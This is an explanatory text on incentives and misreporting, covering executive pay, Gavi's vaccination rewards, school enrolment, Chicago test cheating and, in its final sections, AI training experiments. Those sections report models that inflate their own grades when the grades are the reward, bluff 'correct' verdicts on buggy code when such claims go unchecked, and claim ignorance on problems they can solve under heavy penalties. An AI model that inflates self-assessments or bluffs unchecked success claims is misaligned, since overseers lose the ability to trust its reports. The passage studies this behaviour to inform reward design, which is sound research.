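Researchers cannot randomly assign contracts to chief executives, but they can compare executives in similar circumstances who have different incentives. In 2010, Armstrong and colleagues did this using delta, the sensitivity of a chief executive's wealth to the share price.

They first used 19 characteristics from the year before to estimate how likely each CEO was to have a given level of delta. These included the company's size, risk, debt and growth prospects, the CEO's time in the job and the make-up of the board. The estimate gives each CEO a *propensity score*, a single number that summarizes all 19. Two CEOs with the same score had about the same chance of receiving strong incentives, whatever incentives they actually received.

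They then sorted CEOs into fifths by actual delta and searched for the set of pairs with the smallest total of

(difference in propensity score)² / (difference in fifth)².

Suppose a CEO in the fourth quintile of incentives has a score of 0.60. One possible partner has a score of 0.58 and is in the third quintile, which gives 0.0004 / 1 = 0.0004. Another has a score of 0.56 and is in the lowest quintile, which gives 0.0016 / 9, or about 0.0002. The second is the better partner because the larger difference in incentives outweighs the slightly worse match in circumstances.

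The search produced 4,559 pairs. The researchers compared the two CEOs in each pair and found no sign that a higher delta went with more misreporting. Most of the statistically significant differences showed less misreporting at the companies with the higher delta. Among pairs one fifth apart, for example, 119 companies with the higher delta had a restatement that began in the following year, compared with 153 of those with the lower delta.

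Matching of this kind can balance only what researchers measure, and the score contains no measure of a CEO's honesty or appetite for risk. Armstrong and colleagues explain that some companies may use strong equity incentives to attract executives who enjoy risk, and that these executives may also be more willing to manipulate the accounts. The incentives would then appear to cause misreporting that actually resulted from which executives the companies hired.

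They therefore calculated how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to overturn each significant result, expressed as a number called Γ (gamma). If Γ is 1, two CEOs with the same measured traits had equal odds of receiving the higher delta. If Γ is 2, a hidden trait could have doubled the odds for one of them.

In 86 of the pairs with one CEO in the highest fifth for delta and one in the fourth, exactly one of the two companies had a restatement in the following year. It was the company with the lower delta in 55 pairs and the one with the higher delta in 31. A split this uneven would be unlikely by chance alone (*p* = 0.013). But at a Γ of only 1.37, a hidden trait could raise the probability that it was the company with the lower delta to 1.37 / 2.37, or 58%, in each pair. The expected number of such pairs would then be about 50, close to the 55 observed, even if pay had no effect.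 Armstrong and colleagues therefore treat the result as fragile.

They report a far higher threshold, 6.26, for enforcement actions in the same two fifths, where the SEC accused 29 companies with the lower delta and 9 with the higher. That looks too high, because at a Γ of 6.26 a hidden trait alone could make the accused company the one with the lower delta in up to 86% of pairs, more than the 76% observed. The usual calculation from these counts gives a threshold nearer to 2. The result is more robust than the one for restatements, but a trait that doubled a CEO's odds of holding a lower delta and strongly affected misreporting could explain it.

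There is no agreed standard for how large Γ must be before a result is safe. The answer depends on how strongly one thinks boards and executives choose each other for reasons researchers don't see. Nerve and ambition plausibly affect both a CEO's contract and his accounts, so doubled odds do not seem far-fetched.

The finding also depends on the years covered. The main sample covers 2001 to 2005, when American regulation of company accounts became stricter. When Armstrong and colleagues applied the same matching to the earlier fraud cases that Erickson and colleagues studied, enforcement actions were *more* common among CEOs with the highest delta. A hidden trait could overturn that result more easily than it could overturn the negative relation they found at the bottom of the range. Still, the lack of a positive relation in 2001 to 2005 does not rule one out during the stock-market boom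 of the late 1990s.

### The same company at different times

By 2013 Armstrong and colleagues had turned to vega, which measures how much executives' wealth changes with the volatility of the share price. They used 20,445 company-years of data from 1992 to 2009 and averaged the incentives of each company's five highest-paid executives.

In ordinary regressions without vega, delta predicted larger discretionary accruals on two of three measures, more restatements and more enforcement actions. Once the researchers added vega, only vega predicted misreporting. This is probably because options raise both, so executives with a high delta often have a high vega too.

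Delta can appear to affect misreporting only because it is correlated with vega. In an invented example, 4% of companies with high vega misreport and 2% of those with low vega do, whatever their delta. If 80% of high-delta companies have high vega, but only 20% of low-delta companies do, then 3.6% of high-delta companies misreport, compared with 2.4% of low-delta companies. Delta appears to raise misreporting by half, although it has no effect among companies with the same vega.

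The relation with vega was large. Moving from the lowest tenth of companies, ranked by vega, to the highest was associated with a 3 percentage point increase in the probability of a restatement linked to fraud or misrepresentation, when the average probability was only 3%. For enforcement actions, the increase was 2 percentage points and the average probability was 2%.

Matching gave similar results. Armstrong and colleagues paired companies with similar propensity scores but different vega, much as the 2010 study had done for delta. About 3% of the higher-vega companies had such a restatement, compared with 2% of the lower-vega companies. The rates for enforcement actions were 2% and 1%. When the researchers matched misreporting companies with others of similar size in the same industry, they found a difference in vega but none in delta. In matched samples, neither the 2010 nor the 2013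 study shows delta raising misreporting, so their results are compatible.

The later study also compared each company with itself over time. A company that always keeps sloppy accounts and always pays in options adds to the differences between companies but not to the changes within one. Vega still predicted misreporting in these comparisons, so a fixed feature of the company is an unlikely explanation.

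A change of manager could still explain a rise in misreporting within the same company. Suppose a company replaces a cautious CEO with a bold one and gives the newcomer a large option grant. Its vega and its misreporting may both rise, but this would also happen if only the newcomer's character affected misreporting. In the four-group example, this company has moved from the 10% cell to the 30% cell, and holding the company constant does not show how much of that change came from the contract.

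Armstrong and colleagues also divided vega into a part that came from the terms of option grants and a part that came from recent share-price performance. The relation with misreporting came from the grants, which counts against the possibility that past performance drives both vega and misreporting. But the grants are also the part of vega most open to selection, because a board decides on them with a particular executive in mind, while much of the movement in a share price is outside anyone's control.

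### Changes in pay that come from outside

A change in the law can alter pay for reasons unrelated to any particular executive. Since 2006, American accounting rules have required companies to deduct the estimated value of the options they grant from their reported profit. Many had previously recorded little or no cost for them. The rule removed one reason to prefer options to other pay, and it most affected companies that relied on options.

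A researcher can compare those companies with companies that granted few options before the rule. Suppose that misreporting fell from 6% to 4% among the heavy users and from 3% to 2.5% among the others. The second fall of half a point gives an idea of what would have happened anyway, for instance because auditors had become stricter. The remaining 1.5 points would be the effect of the rule. (These figures are invented.)

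The rule's effect can be attributed to lower vega only under further conditions. Executives who like options might leave once their company stops granting them, which brings selection back. Limiting the comparison to executives who held their posts both before and after the rule removes much of that problem. However, the rule also lowered reported profits most at the companies that granted the most options, and limiting the comparison does not correct for this. A manager who suddenly falls short of a profit target has a new reason to inflate the accounts, which could hide a benefit from weaker option incentives.

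A CEO may hold his existing options for years after the rule takes effect, so his vega falls slowly even if new grants stop at once. A study of only the first year might find no change in misreporting because the incentive had hardly changed.

### Managers who change employers

Researchers can also follow managers from one company to another, which holds the person constant while the pay changes. If a finance director's accounts are unusually optimistic at one company and equally optimistic at the next, where her pay is mostly salary, her own habits are a better explanation than her options. If the optimism appears only where she has a high vega, the incentive is the better explanation.

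The comparison must include both managers who move to more generous contracts and managers who move to less generous ones. Managers may grow bolder with experience, and moves to more generous contracts usually come later in a career than moves away from them. If misreporting rises when vega goes up and falls when it goes down, growing boldness cannot explain both changes.

But a manager who changes employers also gets a new board, a new auditor and new colleagues. Colleagues matter because, in Armstrong et al. (2013), the CEO's own vega added nothing to the prediction of misreporting once the researchers included the vega of the whole top team. A CEO who reports honestly after a move may be as tempted to misreport as before but have a stricter finance director.

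CEOs who move between companies are not typical. Cheng and Farber found that many CEOs leave after a restatement, and those CEOs may struggle to find another top job. A sample of movers would then include too few of the people who misreported most, making personal differences in misreporting look smaller than they are. A developer can train identical copies of an AI model under two different rewards, but a company can't employ the same person under two contracts at once.

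## Public programmes whose reported figures can be checked

The salesperson's employer could check her entries against dispatch records from before and after her move to commission. Researchers can check a public programme in the same way if someone independent measured its results both before and after the rewards began. They calculate

growth in over-reporting = (official − independent figure) after − (official − independent figure) before.

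Subtracting the earlier gap between the official figure and the survey from the later one removes any error that stays the same size. Suppose parents always forget some of their children's injections, so a household survey puts vaccination coverage 5 percentage points too low. The gap is then 5 points too wide in both periods, but its growth is still correct.

An error that changes just as the payments begin, perhaps because clinics start keeping worse records, does not cancel out. As with the accounting rule on options, researchers therefore need a comparison group of countries or services that the reward did not cover.

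### Gavi's $20 for each additional child

Gavi is an alliance of public and private donors that has supported vaccination in poor countries since 2000. Most of its money buys vaccines, but one early scheme paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating with DTP3, the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). According to *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2015), countries could at first apply for these payments if their national income was at most $1,000 per person and their vaccination coverage was below 80%.

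The official count begins with clinic and hospital staff, who record the injections they give. District and regional offices add up those records, and the ministry reports the national total. The government that received Gavi's money therefore also supplied the number that determined the payment.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official reports with household surveys for 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. The parents who answered the surveys had no stake in the payments.

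| | Official reports | Household surveys |
|---|---|---|
| World DTP3 coverage, 1999 | 81% | 69% |
| World DTP3 coverage, 2006 | 90% | 74% |
| Additional children vaccinated, 51 paid countries | 13.9 million | 7.4 million |
| Reward payments | $290 million (paid) | $150 million (due) |

Almost half of the additional children in the official reports were missing from the survey estimates. If the surveys were right, Gavi overpaid by about $140 million. The survey estimate has a 95% uncertainty interval of 5.7 to 9.2 million children, which puts the overpayment between $106 million and $175 million.

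The overstatement varied widely between countries. According to the University of Washington, where the researchers worked, six of the 51 governments overestimated the number of additional children fourfold, ten overestimated it more than twofold, and 23 overestimated it less than twofold. Eight underestimated it. These groups account for only 47 of the 51 countries. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100%, while survey-based coverage was close to 50%.

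Some overstatement could occur even if the reward didn't change how countries report. If a ministry has always counted 20% too many children, it will report a true increase of 100,000 as 120,000. But the 51 countries would have had to count 88% too many all along for this to turn 7.4 million additional children into a reported 13.9 million. A country with true coverage of 60% would have been reporting 113%.

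### Gaps that existed before the payments

The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, objected that a gap between official and survey vaccination figures does not by itself show that Gavi's payments caused over-reporting, because official figures had exceeded survey figures for years in rich and poor countries alike. Parents forget injections, which makes survey figures too low. Health workers may vaccinate the same child twice in a mass campaign, or tick a box without giving the injection, which makes official figures too high. The true figure probably lies between the two.

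The table supports the objection. Official coverage was already 12 points above survey coverage in 1999. By 2006 the gap had grown by only about 4 points, to 16, and these averages include countries that Gavi never paid. Lim and colleagues also found substantial gaps during an earlier international campaign, Universal Childhood Immunisation, which set coverage targets. Targets may therefore have encouraged over-reporting even without a payment for each child, as targets did in the word-making experiments.

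Lim and colleagues tested whether each country's gap changed when it received Gavi's reward payments, after allowing for fixed differences between countries and for changes common to all countries in a given year. The payments significantly increased the gap.

Sandefur and Glassman (2014) extended this test in Africa in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*. The Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), which draws on their work, compares official and survey figures for measles and DTP3 vaccination from 1990 to 2011. The same clinics give both vaccines, but the $20 reward depended only on DTP3. If the gap between official and survey figures grew more for DTP3 than for measles, that suggests that the reward contributed to the difference.

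According to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, Sandefur and Glassman conclude that the reward led 41 African countries to overstate DTP3 coverage by about 5%. That figure is far smaller than Lim and colleagues' near-doubling because it concerns all vaccinated children, while Gavi paid only for the increase.

Suppose a country has a million infants, and true coverage rises from 60% to 66%. The ministry should claim $1.2 million for 60,000 additional children. If it overstates the new total of 660,000 by 5%, it reports 693,000 and claims $1.86 million for 93,000 additional children. This 5% error increases the payment by 55%. Paying only for improvement avoids rewarding past achievements, but it makes the payment very sensitive to small errors in the total.

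### Evidence that points the other way

*Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017) matched 71 national surveys with official figures for the same groups of children and found no greater inflation for DTP3 than for other vaccines. The median gap between official and survey figures was 27 points for DTP3, and between 26 and 30 points for the other vaccines and doses. Dolan and MacNeil had expected countries to inflate DTP3 more because donors and health agencies so often judge programmes by it.

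This result is weak evidence against an effect of the $20 reward. The children were from 2009 to 2013, and Gavi had frozen its reward payments by the end of 2008, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008). The study also compared the sizes of the gaps but did not measure how they had changed. But it does raise a problem for the comparison with measles. If nurses who invent DTP3 injections tend to invent measles ones too, the reward also widens the measles gap, and subtracting that gap makes the reward's effect look too small.

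*Performance Based Reward for Immunization* (Trap, Trap and colleagues, 2011) found that the quality of reporting improved under Gavi's scheme, as did the vaccination system as a whole. The study compared two successive audits in each of nine countries between 2002 and 2005, covering 421 health units.

Gavi combined its payments with these audits and with advice on how to improve, so the advice may have contributed more to the gains than the money did. The audits also assessed how consistent and accurate the reports were, but a clinic can pass on its records without error even if some of the injections in them never took place. Paperwork could therefore improve while clinics invented more injections, and only visits to the children's homes could reveal the invented ones.

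Gavi's support as a whole may also have increased the number of children vaccinated. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used household surveys to avoid inflated official figures. It estimates that Gavi raised vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis by 8.2 points in eligible countries, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 14 points. Dykstra and colleagues compared countries just below Gavi's income limit with countries just above it and found almost no effect on vaccination against the same diseases. Their result applies only to the richest eligible countries, which already vaccinated more of their children and could better afford to buy vaccines themselves. Neither study isolates the effect of the $20 reward, so they cannot show how many real vaccinations it produced for each one falsely reported.

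### How Gavi changed its rules

Gavi later abandoned the $20 scheme but kept paying for performance through other grants. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014) describes the conditions it introduced for those grants. Countries had to arrange independent assessments of their official data and hold two household surveys every five years. If coverage estimates differed by more than 5%, the government had to explain the difference and plan improvements. The previous year's rules had only encouraged countries with discrepancies to improve their data.

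A 5% limit allows a large overclaim if payment depends on the increase in coverage. In the hypothetical country above, an overstatement just under the limit would raise the claim by about half. Better records can also cost an honest government money, because correcting an inflated total lowers the coverage on which its next payment depends. Fan and McQueston were unsure whether the new checks would make official data more accurate or only expose over-reporting. Gavi introduced the checks as general requirements, so their effect is harder to isolate than that of the randomised changes to auditing discussed later.

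### Pupils who appear when grants depend on them

In Sandefur and Glassman's second case, schools gave false figures to their own governments. Many African countries abolished primary school fees and replaced them with central grants based on the number of pupils. Schools had previously raised money from parents, who knew whether their own children attended. Once the grants were introduced, a head teacher could obtain more money and more teachers by reporting more pupils.

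Kenya abolished school fees in 2003, and the education ministry's figures show a large jump in enrolment that year. The Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013) points out that two household surveys show no increase.

Across their full sample, Sandefur and Glassman found that official enrolment exceeded survey enrolment by only 2.4 percentage points before countries abolished fees, and that the gap grew by roughly another 10 points afterwards. They compared countries that had abolished fees with those that had not yet done so, so a general decline in African record-keeping is unlikely to explain the increase. Official figures outside Africa were not overstated in this way.

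The growth of private schools could not explain why official enrolment exceeds survey enrolment. *Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?*, by Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, reports a large shift towards private schooling after 2003 and no net increase in public enrolment. Private schools often fail to report their pupils to the ministry, which should make official enrolment lower than survey enrolment and so hide over-reporting.

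Another explanation, harder to dismiss, is that official figures count registered pupils, while some surveys record attendance. Once registration is free, parents lose nothing by registering a child who rarely attends, or the same child at two schools. The official count would then rise even if every head teacher copied the register accurately. Such cases may explain some of the 10 points.

The enrolment gap was larger than the 5% overstatement of vaccination coverage, but it probably wasted a smaller share of the money. If 80% of children are enrolled and schools report 92%, a government that pays for every pupil pays 15% too much. Gavi paid only for the increase in vaccination, so the smaller overstatement led it to pay almost twice what it owed.

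Ministries may also have passed the schools' figures to donors in good faith. In Kenya, however, one of the two surveys came from the government's own statistics bureau. The government therefore had evidence that contradicted its enrolment figures, so those figures count as misreports in the sense used here even if nobody at the ministry compared the two sources.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

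Test scores can be checked without a household survey, because teachers who alter their pupils' answers leave traces on the answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for those traces in tests from Chicago's public elementary schools.

They combined two signs of cheating. The first was a sharp rise in a class's scores that vanished the following year. Pupils who had really learned more should have kept most of the gain. The second was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of correct answers to hard questions after missing easier ones. A good teacher can produce a large gain, and a class can produce odd answers by chance, but honest classes should rarely show both. If each sign appeared independently in 5% of honest classes, only one in 400 would show both. A rate well above that points to cheating.

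Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true rate could be higher, because changing a few scattered answers would have left no clear pattern. A later retest of selected classes, supervised by outsiders, supported their method. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged, while classes with large gains but normal answer patterns largely kept those gains.

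Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if too few of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. Cheating then rose mainly in classrooms with low-achieving pupils, where the new rules posed the greatest threat. High-achieving classrooms took the same tests but were at little risk under the rules, so they serve as a comparison group, as measles does in the vaccination study.

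### Patients whom British doctors could exclude

In the United Kingdom, a contract introduced in 2004 paid general practices according to the share of eligible patients who received recommended care or reached a health target. Through *exception reporting*, doctors could exclude patients for whom the target was unsuitable, for instance because they were too frail or had refused treatment. This protected patients from needless treatment, but it also allowed doctors to raise their own scores.

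Suppose a practice has 100 patients with diabetes and 70 of them reach the blood sugar target, giving it a score of 70%. If it excludes ten of the 30 who missed the target, its score rises to 70/90, or 78%, without any change in anyone's health.

Under Britain's pay-for-performance scheme, doctors could exclude patients from their targets through exception reporting. Doran and colleagues (2008), in *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians*, found that practices excluded a median of 5.3% of patients. All exclusions, justified or not, accounted for about 1.5% of the scheme's cost, so even if every one had been improper, the loss would have been tiny compared with Gavi's. These figures give little support to the Center for Global Development's view of British medical pay as an example of rewards eroding the quality of information.

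Doran and colleagues found little evidence of widespread gaming. But they had no independent judgement of which patients the doctors should have excluded, so they could only put a rough upper limit on abuse. Their figures also do not show whether doctors raised their scores in other ways, such as by recording a slightly lower blood pressure than they measured.

### Who inside the organisation misreported

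In the invented country above, the ministry reported 33,000 more vaccinated children than there were. A thousand clinics might each have added 33 injections, or one official might have raised the national total. The payment is equally wrong either way, and nobody could tell from a household survey which had happened.

Comparing records at each stage would help show where the false figures were added. If the clinics' registers add up to 693,000, the false entries are in the registers, but if they add up to 660,000, someone further up the chain added the other 33,000. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt traced altered answer sheets to individual classrooms, but either the teacher or an administrator could have changed them after the pupils left.

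The people who make false entries may not receive the reward. Gavi paid governments, and a nurse who made a false entry may have earned nothing from it. Stephen Lim told the University of Washington that the gap might reflect incomplete records in health centres or pressure on staff to meet their supervisors' targets. If those targets drive the false entries, ending the donor's payments will change little unless supervisors also relax the targets.

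Over-reporting may also grow because different people are put in charge. A ministry whose income depends on reported vaccinations may promote district managers who report high totals, including those who have always exaggerated.

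## Training experiments in which an AI model's own verdict earns the reward

Training identical copies of one AI model under different rewards rules out selection effects, such as the possibility that paying for high totals changes who runs the clinics.

Two copies of a model trained under the same reward still drift apart by chance, because each picks its words partly at random and so gives different answers and receives different updates. Researchers therefore repeat a run with several *seeds*, the numbers that determine the random choices. The result also depends on the starting model. A model that already claims success more often may respond more strongly to the same reward, as the staff who preferred performance pay did in the four-group example.

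### A free top mark

Africa and Ting trained their two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Ignored grade | Yes | Outside score |
| Rewarded grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions use the same prompt. In both, the model writes an answer and then grades it between 0 and 1. The conditions differ only in whether that grade or the outside score becomes the reward.

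A short proof shows why a model would be expected to inflate its own grades. Suppose that the model can always give itself a 1, that honest grades for its work average 0.6, and that each round's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous round's. Giving itself a 1 in every round yields a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Grading the first round honestly and giving itself a 1 in every later round yields an average of 0.6 + 9 = 9.6. However much future rewards count, grading a round honestly lowers that round's reward by 1 minus the honest grade, and later rewards can't make up the loss because they are already at their maximum.

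The proof requires that the top mark is always available, that it earns the full reward, and that honest work earns less. In the effort-and-inflation model, this is the case where lying carries no penalty. The proof identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward, but it cannot show that 500 rounds of training will produce it.

The models in the experiment classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. When Llama's own grades were the reward for its summaries, its average reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

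### How much of the inflation came from the reward

*Grade inflation* is the model's average grade minus its measured accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade was ignored, so roughly 60% of the inflation occurred even when the grade had no effect on the reward. Someone who looked only at the rewarded condition would have attributed all of the inflation to the reward. The fixed-wage group in the call-centre experiment prevented the same mistake.

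The remaining 0.37 reflects worse summaries as well as higher grades, because good summaries no longer earned anything once the grade became the reward. If accuracy in the ignored-grade runs was close to the control's 0.20, worse summaries account for about 0.15 of the difference and higher grades for about 0.22. A fourth condition, with rewards unrelated to either the grade or the summary, would help to separate the two effects.

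The 0.55 also needs care. The training update covered the words of the answer and the words of the grade together. In the ignored-grade condition, though, a given summary earned the same reward whether the model graded it 0.9 or 0.3, so training had no systematic reason to move the grade in either direction. Whatever overconfidence the model started with could simply persist. (Rewarding grades for matching the outcome is a different scheme, and this experiment did not include it.)

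The measure of accuracy probably exaggerates that overconfidence. Africa and Ting scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. If the reference reads "The council rejected the stadium plan", then "Local politicians voted down a proposed arena" scores zero because it shares no words with it, although it means much the same. A model that graded this paraphrase at 0.7 would count as overconfident by 0.7. The model also never saw the reference, so its grade did not contradict evidence it had, and the inflation is not clearly a misreport. The difference in overconfidence between conditions is more reliable than the level in either one, since both used the same flawed measure.

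Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20 with the link, and inflation on both film reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative without it. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation because honest work earns less there, which makes the guaranteed top mark more attractive. A simpler possible explanation is that a grade cannot exceed 1, so a model that is right 80% of the time can inflate its grades by only 0.2 on average.

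When their own grades were the reward, Llama mostly stopped doing the work, but Mistral still got 75% of the sums right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting think that capable models may treat honest work and inflation as two sources of reward that add up. But correct sums earned nothing in this condition, so Mistral's accuracy may just reflect an ability that training had not yet degraded.

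### When a bluff beats an attempt

Developers are more likely to check some of a model's claims and trust the rest than to let the model set its own reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study what happens when one of two possible verdicts goes unchecked.

In the main example, a model reads a short Python function and a description of its task. It may answer "correct", without giving a reason, or "buggy", with a *counterexample*, which is an input on which the function fails. One function should return a chosen term of an arithmetic progression but contains a 2 where there should be a 1. Asked for the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it returns 7 instead of 9. A program can confirm a counterexample by running the function on it, but ordinary tests cannot confirm that a function is correct, because an untested input might still break it.

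The model therefore receives a reward of *b* every time it answers "correct" and *r* when it answers "buggy" with a valid counterexample. It receives nothing if the counterexample fails. Bottman and Oblomkov had tests that exposed every bug, but they did not use them to calculate the reward, so that each buggy function represented one that a developer's tests had missed.

On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. An attempt at a counterexample succeeds with probability *p*, so it earns *pr* on average. The training method samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If *k* of *n* answers are bluffs, the expected average is

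[*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*] / *n*.

Subtracting that average from each kind of answer gives

advantage of a bluff = (*n* − *k*)/*n* × (*b* − *pr*),

advantage of an attempt = *k*/*n* × (*pr* − *b*).

Both change sign at *pr* = *b*. In any group with both kinds of answer, training favours honest attempts when *pr*/*b* is above 1 and bluffs when it is below.

Suppose that an attempt to find a valid counterexample succeeds with probability *p* = 0.7, and that a bluff earns an average reward of *b* = 0.3. If the reward for a valid counterexample is *r* = 0.4, an attempt earns only 0.28 on average. In a group of eight answers with three bluffs, the average reward is 0.2875, so each bluff is 0.0125 above it and each attempt is 0.0075 below it. Training therefore slowly removes the attempts. At *r* = 0.5, an attempt earns 0.35 on average, and training removes the bluffs instead. Attempts and bluffs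 earn the same when *r* = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The calculation includes no guilt and no penalty for being caught, so training preserves honest attempts only if they earn more on average than bluffs.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven combinations of model and task. They counted a run as surviving if the model still gave the honest verdict in at least 60% of the relevant cases at the end, and as collapsed if it did so in 20% or fewer. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed. In six of the seven combinations, they found one ratio at which every run collapsed and another at which every run survived. In four of those six, 1 lay between these ratios, and in the other two combinations the models survived at ratios slightly below 1.

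This is good evidence that following the rule is safe, but it locates the threshold only loosely. For the two code models, training collapsed at a ratio of 0.95 and survived at 2.0, with one run at each ratio. The rule also assumes that training only subtracts the group's average reward. The standard version of the method then divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which moves the threshold.

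### The pull of the correct programs

Half of the functions in the code experiment had no bug. For these, "correct" is the right answer and no counterexample can succeed, so training makes the model more likely to answer "correct". Because the model uses the same parameters for all the functions, it also becomes more likely to call the buggy ones "correct".

The condition for an update to make the model more honest on buggy functions then becomes

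*pr*/*b* > 1 + κ, with κ = *s* × (*W*ₒ*c*) / (*W*ₜ*b*).

Here *W*ₜ and *W*ₒ measure how undecided the model still is on buggy and on correct functions. If the model answers "buggy" with probability *h*, a function contributes *h*(1 − *h*), because a group of answers pushes in some direction only if it contains both verdicts. The cost of the wrong verdict on a correct function is *c*, which equals *b* in the code experiment, and *s* measures how far an update on one kind of function carries over to the other. (Strictly, *p* in this formula gives more weight to functions on which the model still wavers.)

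Suppose buggy and correct functions are equally common, updates carry over fully (*s* = 1), and the model calls 50% of buggy functions and 20% of correct ones buggy. Each buggy function then contributes 0.25 and each correct one 0.16, so κ = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. With *p* = 0.7, the reward for a counterexample must be at least 2.34 times *b* for honesty to rise immediately. Once the model calls only 2% of correct functions buggy, κ falls to about 0.08 and the required multiple falls to 1.54.

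So a run can start on the wrong side of the threshold and end on the right side without any change in the reward. One code model trained at a ratio of 1.25 initially identified 66% of buggy functions. That share fell to 26% after ten updates and to zero after thirty, then rose to 39% by the hundredth, when training stopped. Stopping at the fortieth update would have made the loss of honest reporting look permanent.

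To remove the influence of correct functions, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the same model on buggy functions alone. After ten updates it identified 92% of them, with no dip in the rate. But training no longer discouraged it from calling correct functions buggy, and after thirty updates it did so for all of them.

### Falling, recovering and random pay

Runs below the threshold can also recover, because rewarding only valid counterexamples gives the model practice in finding them, which raises *p*. If *pr*/*b* passes 1 while the model still makes attempts, honest verdicts return. If the attempts die out first, training has none left to reinforce. The race in the paper's title is between the improvement in attempts and the spread of bluffing.

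Most of the evidence on the race comes from logic puzzles, which the researchers could generate without limit. The model receives facts and rules and decides whether a given conclusion follows. It earns *b* for answering, without proof, that the conclusion follows, and *r* for answering that it does not follow and correctly listing every conclusion that does.

At a ratio of 0.95, *p* started at 0.77 and needed to reach 0.81. In four runs, the share of honest verdicts on puzzles whose conclusion did not follow fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as *p* rose to about 0.86. One of two runs survived at a ratio of 0.93, and every run collapsed at a ratio of 0.80.

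To test whether the checking made the difference, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced it with a lottery. The lottery paid *r* for the honest verdict with a fixed probability equal to the starting *p*, whether or not the supporting list was right. At the start, honest verdicts therefore earned the same average reward as with checking, but improving the lists did not increase it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed. Of the checked runs, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. Chance would rarely produce such a difference (p-value = 0.015).

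In the checked runs at 0.95, attempts at the end of training were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute about 11 points of this gain to better work and about 1 to the choice of puzzles. A model can raise its success rate by dropping the puzzles it tends to fail, which is another kind of selection effect. Safelite's average output likewise rose partly because slower installers left.

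The researchers also wrote down a prediction before completing one set of runs, in which a model with *p* = 0.66 was trained on harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92. Based on their account of the race, they gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 updates, and the lottery runs no chance. None of the three checked runs recovered, but they ended with 20% to 47% honest verdicts, compared with almost zero in the three lottery runs.

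The race suggests starting training with a large reward for checked verdicts and lowering it once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained that model with rewards only for valid evidence, which raised its *p* to 0.77. With the same low reward as before, its ratio was then 1.07 instead of 0.92. In three runs, its share of honest verdicts never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%. All three runs started from the same improved model, so a lucky first phase could have helped them all.

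The models trained with and without the generous phase ended up very different, even though the final reward was the same. Lying also carried over from one pay scheme to the next in the Australian experiment.

### Paying too much for bug reports

A higher reward for counterexamples may protect honesty, but setting it very high made two code models reject more correct functions. At a reward ratio of 3, the models identified 93% and 87% of buggy functions but accepted only 45% and 52% of correct ones, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they accepted 79% and 78% of correct functions.

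The cause is the same spillover in reverse. A large reward on buggy functions pushes the model towards "buggy" more strongly than the reward on functions without a bug pushes it towards "correct". From measurements on the starting models, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. Honesty on buggy functions rises from the first update only when the ratio is above about 2.1, so only a very narrow range of ratios avoids both the early dip and the false alarms.

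The model earned nothing for these false alarms, because a correct function has no valid counterexample, and each time it missed the *b* it would have received for the right answer. The models of human misreporting discussed earlier assume that people lie only when they gain from it. In training, rewarding a true report in one case can produce false reports in other cases, where they reduce the reward.

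### A verdict on someone else's program

In these experiments, the model judged functions it was given rather than its own work. A coding agent that writes "all tests pass" is reporting on its own work, and it may have seen the test results. The two rewards have the same structure if nobody checks a claim of success but an admission of failure must come with evidence. It is an open question whether the same threshold would apply to the coding agent.

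One of the seven combinations comes closer to a self-report. A model answering school mathematics problems earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Attempting a problem pays on average if

*p* − (1 − *p*)λ > 0, or λ < *p*/(1 − *p*).

At the model's *p* of 0.70, the limit is about 2.3. When the penalty was well above that limit, the model understated its ability, as the drinks company understated its expected sales. It stopped answering and claimed not to know, even on problems it could solve.

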